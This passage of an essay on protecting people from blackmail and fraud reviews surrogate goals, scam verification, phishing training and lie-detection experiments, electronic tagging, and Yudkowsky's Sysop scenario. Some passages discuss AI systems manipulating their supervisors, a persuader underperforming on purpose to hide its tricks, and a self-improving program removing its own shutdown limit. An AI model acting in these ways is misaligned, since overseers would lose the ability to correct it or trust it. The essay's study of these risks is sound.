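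The parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, which would give them a second bargaining problem. DiGiovanni also argues that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, because an agent will set its demands more carefully while it still has something to lose. An early blanket promise never to give in could therefore rule out a surrogate goal later. He reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with extensive explanation, so they may not avoid this mistake without help.

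Real disputes also involve more than a choice between paying and refusing. Bob could answer Alice's advertisements with his own, but he has no obvious equivalent response when she burns money. A real threat may also draw in a third company that a surrogate threat would not affect. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases it is hard to say what the agent's matching response should be.

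Surrogate goals are of limited use to the woman with the stolen files. She could give one to an assistant that negotiates for her, but the man would have to understand the arrangement, trust it and be able to prove that he had carried out the harmless threat. Surrogate goals are much better suited to AI agents that can inspect each other's instructions than to a frightened person dealing with an anonymous stranger.

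## Shielding people from deception

Most defences against blackmail don't work against a scammer who poses as an employee of his victim's bank. She doesn't want to refuse him, because she thinks he is helping her. A vow never to pay criminals doesn't stop her either, because she believes she is sending the money to herself. A protector has to correct her belief or make sure that acting on it does no harm.

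### Answering lies with the truth

American free-speech law contains a well-known argument for informing a liar's audience instead of restraining the liar. In Whitney v. California (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for false and harmful speech is "more speech, not enforced silence", provided there is time to expose the falsehood through discussion. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in United States v. Alvarez (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. The Stolen Valor Act made this a crime, and the Court struck the act down. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the nine justices, pointed out that the press and the public had already exposed and ridiculed Alvarez, and that the government could publish a list of recipients that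 anyone could check.

Kennedy accepted that the law may punish lies told to obtain money, so the fake bank employee cannot claim the protection that Alvarez got. But the argument also includes the practical claim that true information can defeat a lie without anyone silencing the liar. If that is right, a protector can help the woman even when the man is calling from abroad under a false name.

The claim depends on Brandeis's condition that there is time, and on the audience hearing the reply. Alvarez lied in public, where anyone could look him up, and nobody lost money in the meantime. The man on the phone lies to one person in private, so nobody else can contradict him, and he tells her to stay on the line and act at once. Her bank may have posted an accurate warning about this scam, but it helps only if she has seen it and thinks of it during the call, because by the next morning the money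 is gone.

Even a correction that arrives before the decision can come too late to have much effect. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from the game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a prize that averaged over 13,000 pounds. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Nearly all contestants promise to split, but they steal 46 percent of the time. Viewers predicted poorly who would steal, and a simple algorithm did significantly better.

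In a second experiment, participants watched 20 clips. In some groups, four carried a flag based on the algorithm's prediction, two for contestants very likely to steal and two for contestants very likely to split. When viewers saw the flag before the clip, the gap between their beliefs about the two kinds of contestants grew more than fivefold, and their predictions became more accurate. When they saw it after the clip, their beliefs changed much less and their accuracy did not significantly improve. Most viewers who saw the flag afterward said they had relied on their own impression.

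Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also compared 13 earlier studies of advice from algorithms. The advice influenced people in all nine studies where they received it before forming a judgement, and had little or no effect in the four where they received it afterwards. The studies covered subjects from radiology to restaurant inspections and differed in more than timing, so the experiment is better evidence. But its viewers were only watching other people's promises. Someone who has spent twenty minutes on the phone with a friendly scammer posing as a bank employee may be even less likely to change their mind.

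A scam warning on the payment screen comes late, because by then the victim has heard the scammer's whole story. A warning when the phone rings would probably help more. An AI protector could also speak up during the call, which a newspaper or a public database cannot do. This is the best reason to think AI could make counterspeech work against fraud, where it has usually failed.

The protector can base such a warning on verified facts about the caller and the payment, without judging what the caller says, or on its own assessment of the content of the call.

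### Verifying without judging content

The man claims to work for the woman's bank, and a protector can test this without listening to the conversation. His phone company can attach a digital signature to the call to vouch that he is entitled to use the number displayed, and her phone company can check it. This makes it harder for him to display the bank's number, but he can still call from his own number and say he works in the fraud department. She can check that claim by hanging up and calling the number on her card. Her bank's app could also show whether the bank is calling her at that moment.

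Confirmation of the payee's name works later in the scam, when she enters the details of the "safe account". Her bank compares the name she types with the name on that account. If she types her own name, because the man has told her the account is hers, the bank reports a mismatch.

A delay before payment gives a potential victim time to mention the call to her daughter or ring the bank, and gives the bank's warnings time to reach her. In Brandeis's terms, it allows time for counterspeech. The delay does not itself verify anything.

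If the man sends her to a copy of the bank's website instead of phoning, a password manager can protect her. It stores her password with the address of the real site and fills it in only there, so the password box on the copy stays empty, however convincing the page looks. Hardware keys for logging in offer similar protection. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, suggest that both tools may be a better investment than training people to recognise phishing (fake messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password). They add that the tools protect against only certain kinds of phishing and can be awkward to use.

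A great advantage of these methods is that a more convincing story cannot make a false web address match the real one. The protector also does not have to decide what is true. A bank can compare two names without a theory of deception, and it treats honest and dishonest callers the same unless the names differ.

A scammer's best response to a check on a bank transfer is to persuade the victim to ignore it. He can tell her that the recipient's name will look wrong because the account is new, or that she must not call the bank because thieves have an accomplice there. Checks she can dismiss with one tap are therefore weaker than checks she cannot turn off during the call. She can commit in advance to a waiting period for large transfers, just as a target of blackmail can put her savings out of her own reach.

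The amount of protection needed to deter a phone scammer depends on what each call costs him. Suppose a call takes 5 dollars' worth of his time and 2 percent of the people he calls send him 2,000 dollars, so he takes in an average of 40 dollars per call. If three independent checks each stop half of the remaining victims from paying, only 0.25 percent pay and he breaks even. If software makes the calls for 10 cents each, he profits as long as more than one person in 20,000 pays, and it would take nine such checks to make the calls unprofitable. Real checks are not independent, because someone who accepts the scammer's reason for ignoring one warning will probably ignore the next.

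A more basic limit is that verification mainly catches lies about identity. A salesman who gives his real name, calls from his own number and takes payment into his company's account passes every check, even if the investment he is selling is worthless. To protect people from him, someone has to judge his claims about the investment.

### Training people to recognise lies

The oldest approach to judging content is to teach people to judge it themselves. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Security specialists call this embedded training. In the fake-bank version, the equivalent would be a harmless practice call from the woman's real bank, followed by a short lesson if she agreed to move her money.

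Ho and colleagues tested embedded training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, over eight months in 2023. Every employee received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The provider randomly assigned each employee to a control group or one of four kinds of training. The training was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either gave general advice or discussed the email that had fooled the person. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

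Employees in the training groups clicked less often, but only by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake request to reset an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, while a fake notice about vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. When the email was about a problem with a login account, 3.4 percent of the control group clicked, compared with about 1.1 percent of the trained groups. For the vacation notice, about 31 percent clicked with or without training.

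Small differences of this kind offer an organisation little protection, because an attacker may need only one person to click. Suppose he writes to 20 employees, who each independently have a 10 percent chance of clicking. The chance that at least one of them clicks is 88 percent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 percent, the chance of at least one click is still 82 percent.

The hospital's employees also had to complete a longer online course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken this course and how likely they were to click. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because there was no untrained group.

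A weakness of embedded training is that only people who fall for an email receive the lesson. About 10 percent did in a typical month, but 56 percent of the staff clicked at least once during the eight months, so avoiding one email was a poor sign that a person didn't need training. Those who received the lesson mostly ignored it. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them.

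People who had completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click later than people who had received one without finishing it. This may mean that good training works if people pay attention, or that careful people are more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues note that completing a static page brought no such benefit, which suggests that carefulness isn't the whole explanation, but they leave the question open. Among those assigned static pages, each additional page completed was associated with an 18.5 percent higher likelihood of clicking. The people who completed more pages may have been those more prone to clicking, although the analysis accounted for previous failures.

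Earlier research had cast doubt on the practice. In a company-wide experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) showed a voluntary training page to half of the participants after they fell for an email. In the group with training, 801 people clicked on two or more dangerous emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. According to Ho and colleagues, a later study with a partner company, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* by Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), found small improvements, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing the next test worked as well as the lessons. The reminder that phishing exists may have helped people more than anything they learned. The study's interviews with 25 participants also showed that training could leave employees confused or overconfident.

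Many laboratory studies have reported better results, but their volunteers spent minutes on the material, in one case about a quarter of an hour, while employees with other work to do closed the page. The women in Senn's trial of sexual assault resistance also took a supervised course with trained facilitators. The workplace findings therefore leave open whether people can learn to spot lies, but they show that a brief lesson right after someone is fooled adds little. A bank that relied on practice calls should expect the same.

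### Giving people a lie detector

If people will not learn to recognise lies, software might do it for them. People are poor at it to begin with. They tend to assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, an idea known as truth-default theory. This assumption serves them well when most of what they hear is true, but the fake bank employee exploits it.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, examined what happens when people can consult an algorithm. They asked participants to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend, and paid them extra if a reader believed the false one. They trained a language model on 1,536 of these statements. It classified 67 percent of them correctly, recognising 81 percent of the lies but only 53 percent of the true statements.

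Another 2,040 people then acted as judges. Each read one statement, knew that half of all statements were lies, and earned 50 pence for a correct answer. An accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The experiment randomly divided the judges into four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, and another always saw the algorithm's prediction. The remaining two could ask to buy the prediction for 5 pence, but in one of them everyone who asked was told it was unavailable and got the money back.

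The reported percentages imply the following counts:

| Group | Lies correctly called lies, out of 255 | True statements wrongly called lies, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 40 | 58 |
| Prediction requested but unavailable | 55 | 63 |
| Prediction always shown | 94 | 61 |
| Prediction available for a fee | 83 | 79 |
| The algorithm's own predictions | 206 | 120 |

Without help, only 19 percent of judges accused the writer, and most of those accusations were wrong. When everyone saw the prediction, accusations rose to 30 percent, and nearly all of the additional accusations were correct. This is the most encouraging result for shielding, because judges detected more deception without making noticeably more false accusations.

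The group that had to ask for the prediction did worse. About 31 percent of its members paid for it, and 58 percent of those accused the writer. When the algorithm classified a statement as a lie, 85 percent of the people who had asked for its prediction accused the writer, compared with 40 percent of those who saw it automatically. The group that had to ask made 43 more correct accusations than the group with no algorithm, but also 21 more false ones, and its overall accuracy was no better than chance. People who asked but got no prediction were not significantly more likely to accuse than those who had not asked, so von Schenk and colleagues doubt that the algorithm simply attracted suspicious people. They suggest that it may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto a machine.

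A detector that the woman can consult on her phone when she has doubts may therefore influence her more than one that comments on every call. That is good if the detector is accurate, but the algorithm in the experiment would flag too many honest callers to be tolerable. If 5 in every 100 callers who say they are from her bank are lying, and the algorithm performs as it did on weekend plans, it would catch 4 of the 5 but also flag about 45 of the 95 honest callers. A purpose-built detector could do much better, because real scam calls follow scripts and may be easier to recognise. But half the statements in the experiment were lies, which makes any detector that flags many honest people look more accurate than it would be on calls that are mostly honest.

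In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would follow a better detector. They made up the verdicts of a fictitious AI to control how accurate and confident it appeared. The 373 participants in the final sample read short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. They saw the AI's verdict on each account, marked on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and then gave their own on the same scale. The AI was right 89 percent of the time for half of the participants and 54 percent of the time for the rest.

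Participants rightly followed the accurate AI more closely. But when it classified a statement as a lie, they adjusted its verdict by an average of 17 points out of 100 towards truth, compared with only 3 points towards deception when it classified a statement as true. The more confident the AI was that someone was lying, the further participants departed from its verdict.

Part of this pattern could come from the scale. A very confident verdict lies near one end, so a cautious participant who always answers near the middle will be far from it. That cannot explain everything, because people's departures from the AI's verdicts did not grow with its confidence when it classified statements as true. Loconte and colleagues point to the social consequences of calling someone a liar and to people's inflated view of their own ability. Participants who thought they could outperform the AI departed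 from it more.

Their caution made the results worse when the AI was accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement received a higher truth score than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but participants who saw its verdicts and then made the final judgement scored only 0.76. The inaccurate AI scored 0.54 alone, and participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.57, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

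These participants had nothing to lose by believing a liar, unlike a woman about to transfer her savings. "Hang up and ring the number on your card" is also easier for her to act on than "This man is lying to you", because she doesn't have to accuse anybody, and an honest bank employee has no reason to object. A detector can therefore be wrong more often and still be useful if it prompts her to check the call instead of telling her the caller is lying. I think this is the most promising way to combine the two approaches.

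### Finding manipulation techniques in advance

A detector trained on past scams may miss new ones. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023) proposes discovering new manipulation techniques before anyone uses them in earnest. Davidson is mainly concerned that a capable AI system might manipulate the people who supervise it, but this approach could also help people who face human fraudsters.

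The proposal divides the work among several AI systems. Developers first train a persuader, in a secure environment, to convince people of statements that the developers already know to be true or false. It may use any trick that works. An analyser then studies the conversations and describes the tricks in terms that people can understand. Next, developers train more limited detectors to recognise these tricks and alert people during real conversations. The persuader tries again against people who have the detectors' help, and the cycle repeats until it yields no new tricks.

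Developers would release the detectors but never the persuader. The detectors could detect techniques that other deployed AI systems had not been trained to use. Davidson thinks this could keep people's defences ahead as each new generation of AI brings new ways to manipulate them. People could check the detectors by sampling their output, because every alert would refer to a technique that a person can recognise.

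Davidson suggests that the detectors could report how much more common a technique is in deception than in honest persuasion. This would not require them to determine whether a statement is false. Suppose that one in ten calls from people who claim to be bank employees is fraudulent, and that fraudulent callers ask for secrecy three times as often as honest ones. The odds of fraud are 1 to 9 before such a request and 3 to 9 after it, so the probability rises from 10 to 25 percent. Three independent signs of this strength would raise it to 75 percent. In practice, secrecy, urgency and a "safe account" tend to come from the same script, so the three together would raise the probability by less.

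Davidson acknowledges many weaknesses. An AI may use techniques in one setting that it never used in testing, and some techniques may be beyond human understanding. A persuader with its own aims might deliberately perform badly to hide its best tricks. Detectors that examine individual messages would miss manipulation by omission, such as a chatbot that never says anything good about a particular group. Researchers would have to compare many of its answers to find that. Experiments with human participants would take time that a company racing competitors may not have.

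#### Where nobody knows the right answer

In a reply to Davidson, Wei Dai asks whether the method would work for philosophical topics. The persuader's training requires a set of statements known to be true or false. In philosophy, people don't agree on such a set, or on which arguments are good and which are manipulative. There may also be ways to mislead people that are specific to philosophy, which training on science or history would not reveal.

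Lukas Finnveden answers that people could learn good habits of reasoning, such as recognising misleading arguments, where they can check the results, and then apply them where they cannot. He argues that this may be how humans became able to reason about philosophy, since evolution selected for success in the practical world. Dai grants that this could help but thinks it plausible that philosophical reasoning partly relies on a different kind of thinking, which practice on factual questions would not capture.

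Their disagreement matters little in the fake bank case, because the caller either works for the bank or doesn't. It matters more for an assistant that warns people about manipulation in politics, religion or ethics. Its developers would have to decide which emotional appeals are manipulative, and people who disagree about an appeal's conclusion will often disagree about whether the appeal is manipulative. The assistant can limit this problem by flagging only factual claims and techniques that are deceptive on any view, but this leaves people exposed to subtler influence.

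#### Teaching the attacker

Roger Dearnaley objects that if the research finds techniques that work reliably on people, criminals, autocrats and advertisers could use them too. It is hard to teach the public to resist a trick without revealing it, and the knowledge stays dangerous until everybody has the training or the software. He compares the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and suggests it might be best to destroy the results. David Johnston draws the same comparison. He expects the proposal to be most useful against mass-produced misinformation, and asks whether it would produce methods of deception that nobody would otherwise have developed. Davidson himself lists a leak before the defences are ready as one of the risks.

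Dearnaley also argues that such techniques may be hard to find. Humans have long competed at deceiving one another and at seeing through deception, so they have probably evolved some resistance to tricks that a human-level mind could devise. Finding a devastating new technique would then probably require superhuman ability, though that is the case Davidson wants to prepare for.

The objection is weaker when criminals already know the technique. They invented the "safe account" story, so a detector for it teaches them almost nothing and warns many potential victims. A trick that a persuader discovers in a laboratory raises a stronger objection, because the defenders' own research introduces it. Keeping the technique unpublished inside the detector would reduce the danger, but it would also prevent people from checking what the detector does, and Davidson counts the ability to check among the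 proposal's main attractions. Testing on simulated people would avoid some risk to participants, but an accurate simulation of how people are manipulated would also give attackers something to practise on.

#### Evidence since the proposal

In the last step of Davidson's plan, a person has to act on an alert. The lie-detection experiments of 2024 and 2025 are relevant to this step, though they were not designed to test the plan, and their results are mixed. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people caught more lies when they saw an algorithm's predictions automatically, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that early flags improved accuracy. But Loconte and colleagues found that people resist the confident accusations that a good detector would often make.

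All of these experiments gave people only a verdict or flag. Davidson's detectors would also name the technique, so the woman could see for herself that the caller had forbidden her to ring her bank. A reason she can check may persuade her when a score would not. Researchers could test this by giving one group the verdict alone and another the verdict with the technique named, then counting how many people in each group still send the money.

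## Restraining the person or system that would threaten or deceive

If a scammer can't place the call or a blackmailer can't send the letter, it doesn't matter whether the target is alert, brave or well advised. By contrast, a scam warning works only if the target acts on it, and a vow never to pay works only if the blackmailer has heard of it.

Restraint also protects people whom nobody has thought of shielding. Suppose the fake bank employee calls 2,000 people a month and 2 percent of them send him money, which makes 40 victims. A warning that saves half of them still leaves 20, and it has to reach all 2,000 people because nobody knows in advance which 40 will believe him. Cutting off his phone line protects everyone on his list, including those he would have told a different story. But if he can get a new line in three days, disconnecting him spares only about four people. The value of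 restraint depends on how long it lasts and how hard it is for him to get around.

### From a refused request to a prison cell

The mildest restraint is to withhold a tool, as when an AI model refuses to write the blackmailer's letter. He loses nothing he had before and can still write the letter himself. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for building a benevolent AI, imagined systems that refuse in this way. One works eagerly on defences against dangerous nanotechnology but won't develop weapons. Another won't aim cigarette advertisements at anyone, and tells its employer to buy a less intelligent program instead. As that reply suggests, the weakness of withholding a tool is that the customer can go elsewhere.

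Closing the man's account goes further, because it also stops him from using the service for harmless things. An AI company that finds extortion letters in a customer's history can do this, and so can a bank or a phone company. He may be able to open another account under a false name, but that takes time.

Blocking a single act is narrower, but it can be more intrusive. A company that closes an account only withdraws its own service, whereas a device that blocks its owner's message stops him from using his own property. This ranking is rough, because a shopkeeper who loses her only bank account suffers more than a man who can't send one letter.

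Monitored conditions, such as an electronic tag, leave a person at liberty but forbid certain places or hours and record whether he obeys. Confinement removes nearly all his means of reaching a target. People who have experienced both seem to find monitoring less restrictive. In *An evaluation of the NSW Domestic Violence Electronic Monitoring program*, Boiteux and Teperski (2023) describe interviews with 16 men who had worn tags in New South Wales. Twelve said the tag made it harder to find or keep steady work, but most preferred it to a longer stay in prison.

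If the would-be perpetrator is an AI system, its developer can also change what the system is trying to do. This stretches the definition of restraint, since it alters the system's reasons as well as its abilities, but Yudkowsky thought that capable systems would require it. He describes a self-improving program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. It should stop improving itself after 50,000 improvements that its programmers haven't checked, and shut down at 51,000. A primitive program can't interfere with this limit, but one that understands its own code might remove the limit as a bug unless it accepts the reason for having it. Yudkowsky concludes that, beyond a certain level of ability, safeguards have to be ones the system agrees with.

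The same reasoning applies to extortion. If operators only block an AI agent's threatening letters, the agent may look for another channel as long as extortion still serves its goals. Training that made it unwilling to extort would prevent extortion through any channel, provided the training still worked in situations the developers hadn't foreseen.

### How often a block has to work

The threat game from the discussion of shielding also shows how reliable restraint must be. The threatener again spends 5 to demand 30 from a target who will pay. Now suppose that a protector blocks a share b of his threats after he has spent the 5 but before they reach her. If being blocked costs him nothing more, his expected profit is

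(1 − b) × 30 − 5 = 25 − 30b.

This stays positive until b reaches 25/30, or about 0.83, so the protector has to block five threats in six to make the threat unprofitable. A refusal rate of 0.71 was enough to do the same, because a refusal sometimes leads the threatener to spend another 10 on carrying out the threat, and a block does not.

If being blocked costs him 20, perhaps because he loses an account he has spent months building up, his expected profit becomes

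(1 − b) × 30 − 20b − 5 = 25 − 50b,

and stopping half of his threats is enough.

The penalty for being blocked matters even more when threats are easy to make. Suppose software cuts the cost of making each threat from 5 to 0.1. If the threatener loses nothing when blocked, the protector has to stop 99.7 percent of threats to deter him, which no real filter is likely to do. If he loses 20 each time, stopping 60 percent is enough. A chatbot that only refuses to write an extortion letter is therefore a weak deterrent against someone who can ask a thousand times. A company can deter him with a much less accurate filter if it closes his account at each attempt and makes new accounts hard to get.

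He may also try again. If the protector blocks half of his threats without penalizing him, he needs two attempts on average to get one through. He then spends 10 instead of 5 to collect 30, and his target is no better off than before. So unless a block makes the next attempt harder, blocking protects her only if it works often enough to make him give up.

Restraint has an advantage over refusal when the threatener can't repeat the threat. Blocking half of his threats cuts the target's average loss from 30 to 15, even if he isn't deterred at all. If she instead refuses half of them, her average loss rises to 40, because she loses 50 on average each time she refuses.

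Shielding and restraint also make each other easier, because the lower demand that goes with a smaller harm takes less blocking to make unprofitable:

| Harm to the target | Highest demand she would pay (just under) | Blocking rate needed if a block costs him nothing | Blocking rate needed if a block costs him 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
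| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

### Electronic tags on domestic abusers

Domestic abuse cases provide evidence on what happens when authorities restrain threatening people without imprisoning them. A court or probation officer forbids a man to go near his former partner, and a GPS tag on his ankle tracks his location. If he enters an exclusion zone around her home, the system alerts a monitoring centre.

In New South Wales, some women also carry a paired device, which creates an exclusion zone that moves with them. Boiteux and Teperski compared 226 tagged men and women on parole with 768 untagged parolees who met the programme's recorded conditions. They weighted the untagged group to match the tagged group on observed characteristics. Within a year of release, the tagged parolees were 10.5 percentage points less likely to commit a new domestic violence offence. The Echo's *DV reoffence reduced by electronic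 ankle devices* (2023) puts the relative reduction at 32.9 percent. These figures imply that about 32 percent of the untagged group and about 21 percent of the tagged group reoffended in this way. Breaches of protection orders also fell, by 8.7 percentage points.

A newer study from England and Wales found no such effect. Since August 2023, probation officers in a growing number of regions have been able to tag people at risk of committing domestic abuse when they leave prison. Foster and Youle (2026), in *Electronic Monitoring of Domestic Abuse Perpetrators on Licence*, matched 225 tagged people with 225 similar people without such a tag, and counted reports of domestic violence in a national police database. During the tagging period, 98 of the tagged group (44 percent) and 89 of the comparison group (40 percent) had at least one recorded incident. The difference could easily be chance,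 since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 5.1 percentage point reduction to a 13.1 point increase. The tagged group had fewer incidents in total, 173 against 195.

Foster and Youle call their method experimental and warn against drawing conclusions yet. It may make the tags look worse than they are, for two reasons. The comparison group included people whom probation officers could have tagged but decided not to, sometimes because they thought a tag unnecessary, so the tagged group may have been more dangerous in ways that weren't recorded. People under closer watch may also have more of their violence reported. In New South Wales the bias could favour the tags, if staff chose people they expected to cooperate. Boiteux and Teperski accept that such unobserved differences might explain some of their result.

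Earlier studies also disagree. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's register of evaluated programmes, summarises research by Grommon, Rydberg and Carter (2017) on defendants awaiting trial for violence against a partner. They compared 573 tagged defendants with 910 under ordinary supervision, adjusting for the tagged group's higher risk scores. The tags had no significant effect on new arrests, for domestic violence or anything else, though tagged defendants missed fewer meetings with their supervising officers. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective". *GPS Monitoring Technologies and Domestic Violence* (Erez, Ibarra and colleagues, 2012), an older American evaluation, had more favourable results. Defendants with satellite tags broke fewer programme rules than those on older kinds of electronic monitoring.

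In South Australia, Sced and colleagues (2020) followed 197 men on bail who wore electronic tags and were confined to their homes. According to Boiteux and Teperski's review, their rate of new domestic violence offences was 62 percent lower than that of similar men on bail without tags. Because the tagged men were also confined, it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the tags. The tagged men also committed technical breaches at more than twice the rate of the others, largely because the tags detected breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

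| Place | People tagged | Compared with | Change in domestic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 226 parolees | 768 weighted parolees | 10.5 points lower |
| England and Wales | 225 people released from prison | 225 matched people | No significant difference |
| Western United States | 573 defendants awaiting trial | 910 defendants under ordinary supervision | No significant difference |
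| South Australia | 197 men on bail, confined at home | Matched men on bail | Rate 62 percent lower |

None of these studies assigned tags at random. The evidence on offenders in general is stronger and more encouraging. Williams and Weatherburn (2022), in *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, took advantage of the near-random assignment of cases to judges in New South Wales courts, where some judges choose tags over prison more often than others. For non-violent offences, tagging, the milder restraint, reduced the probability of reoffending by 22 percentage points after five years and 11 points after ten, compared with prison. Brunton-Smith (2026), in *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring*, found that curfew tags in England and Wales also significantly reduced reoffending while people wore them. But a man who wants to control one particular woman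 is less likely than a burglar, who can choose any house, to give up because a tag makes an opportunity less convenient.

#### Why a tag may fail

An ankle tag can't physically stop its wearer from offending, but Boiteux and Teperski describe two ways it might reduce offending. It may deter the wearer by raising the risk of getting caught, or it may help supervisors keep him to a plan that includes work or treatment for alcohol problems. Deterrence works only if somebody responds promptly to alerts. Otherwise, in the game's terms, the tag barely lowers the wearer's expected payoff from offending.

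The American programme's supervising officers couldn't arrest anyone and had to ask the police to go. In England and Wales, 64 percent of the 155 probation officers who had used the scheme found it helpful for managing everyday risks, but about 60 percent of the 162 surveyed lacked confidence in accessing the tag data. Officers often had to guess which period to request. One hadn't realised that exclusion zones needed a separate instruction, so nobody was monitoring the zone. Staff who support victims complained that officers sometimes responded too leniently to breaches, and officers said they sometimes learned of breaches too late to act.

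CBS News' *Domestic violence survivor learns man responsible is free* describes a worse failure in Illinois. A man under court orders not to contact a former girlfriend called her 84 times and texted her 698 times within two weeks. After she moved 30 miles away, he left gifts at her door. A judge had ordered him to wear two monitoring bracelets, but he cut them off. Court records showed that he had been breaking the terms for nearly a year when police stopped him over a broken tail light, and nobody had warned the woman.

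An AI protector could notice an exclusion zone that nobody had switched on, monitor the location data continuously, and warn the woman as soon as a tag stopped transmitting, but it couldn't provide the police officer who has to go to her door. Even a perfect location record wouldn't include 698 text messages. Probation staff in England and Wales recognised that the tags are unsuited to psychological abuse and online harassment, and Foster and Youle's count of violent incidents leaves out coercive control. To restrain someone who threatens by phone, a protector would have to act on the messages themselves.

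### An operating system for the Solar System

Yudkowsky's 2001 book describes a much more complete form of restraint, which he called the Sysop Scenario, after "system operator". In it, a benevolent AI that has far surpassed human abilities becomes the underlying operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. People do as they please with whatever they own, but if a man tries to turn his property into a laser aimed at your house, the matter stops responding to him and he gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy. He uses it to argue that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

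Communities could still live by different rules on top of this system, much as different programs run on one computer. Anyone who wanted to could live on Earth with old technology. But if someone set up a community in which he could create and abuse another conscious being, the underlying system would intervene.

Yudkowsky developed the idea in response to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. He thought Egan hadn't explained why being free, immortal and rich would be enough to make everyone peaceful. He gives two arguments for the Sysop, one that applies if attackers can overcome defences and one that applies if they can't.

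#### One aggressor among many

Suppose every AI that surpasses human ability founds its own polis, and people choose the polis whose values they like. Most founders are benevolent, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually one founder is an evil aggressor, and it overruns everyone in the Solar System who isn't behind the impregnable defences of an existing superintelligence. Yudkowsky compares this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up.

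The argument assumes that every new founder has some chance of being an aggressor and that this chance doesn't shrink too quickly. If the chance is 1 percent for each founder, the probability of at least one aggressor is about 10 percent with ten founders, 63 percent with a hundred, and over 99 percent with five hundred. But an aggressor isn't guaranteed. If the chance started at 1 percent and halved with each new founder, the probability of an aggressor ever appearing would stay below 2 percent, however many founders there were. The chance might fall like this if builders learned from earlier work or established powers inspected each newcomer. That would be less likely if AI became easy enough to build in secret.

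The case for a single system also depends on one aggressor being able to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky points out that no present-day shield can withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, but says that either attack or defence could win at the limits of technology. In his example, the aggressor arrives after many benevolent powers, which might contain it together. To do so, they would have to notice it in time and be willing to fight for people outside their borders. If they could reliably contain aggressors, humanity wouldn't need a single system.

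Finally, the single system has to be safer than the many powers it replaces, even though it is as likely to turn out badly as any one of them. If each founder has a 1 percent chance of being bad, the risk of at least one bad founder is 1 percent with a single system and 63 percent with a hundred independent powers. But if the single system turned out badly, nobody would be left to resist it. Yudkowsky's support for letting a benevolent AI seek such power depends on the assumption that power corrupts only humans, a tendency he attributes to evolution.

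#### Captives behind a perfect defence

The other argument assumes the opposite, that every community has perfect defences. No aggressor could then conquer its neighbours. But a ruler could create trillions of conscious beings inside his own polis and torture them, and his polis's defences would keep outsiders from stopping him.

This is the strongest argument for restraint in Yudkowsky's text, because it applies even if shielding works perfectly. The blackmailer's target has a phone, a bank and perhaps a lawyer, and a protector can strengthen any of them. The captives have only what the ruler gives them, and no helper can reach them to provide a fallback.

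A supporter of shielding could reply that the mistake is protecting territories instead of people. If every individual had an unbreakable right to leave, the ruler would soon have nobody to torture. This would work for people who brought their protection with them when they moved to the polis, but people the ruler created there would have the same right only if something outside his control was present from the start to give it to them. Shielding every individual would therefore require a presence inside every community, which is the feature of the Sysop that its opponents dislike most.

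Outsiders might also pay the ruler to treat his captives well. But anyone who knew they would pay would have a reason to create captives, just as ransom payments encourage kidnapping. Refusing to pay would deter rulers who wanted the money but not those who enjoyed cruelty.

The argument is weaker if defences are strong but not perfect. If a hundred communities acting together could break into any single one, they could rescue captives without a permanent system underneath them all. But they could also break into a peaceful community they merely disliked, so they would need an agreement about when to intervene and some way to enforce it. The argument also assumes that someone would want to run a community that holds captives, which history gives little reason to doubt, and that they would have the means. Nobody knows whether the means will ever exist, because that depends on whether conscious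 beings can run as software.

#### What the scenario depends on

Yudkowsky wrote that whether the Sysop was desirable depended on its predicted outcome, and that he would no longer have reason to expect it if someone showed that neither problem existed or that the system wouldn't help. He also allowed that some facts could favour many independent civilisations, for instance if no single entity can be trusted with power, or if people who hate the idea of a Sysop would suffer more from it than captives would suffer without it. The AI would decide based on its moral principles and whatever it found out, rather than having the programmers settle the matter in advance.

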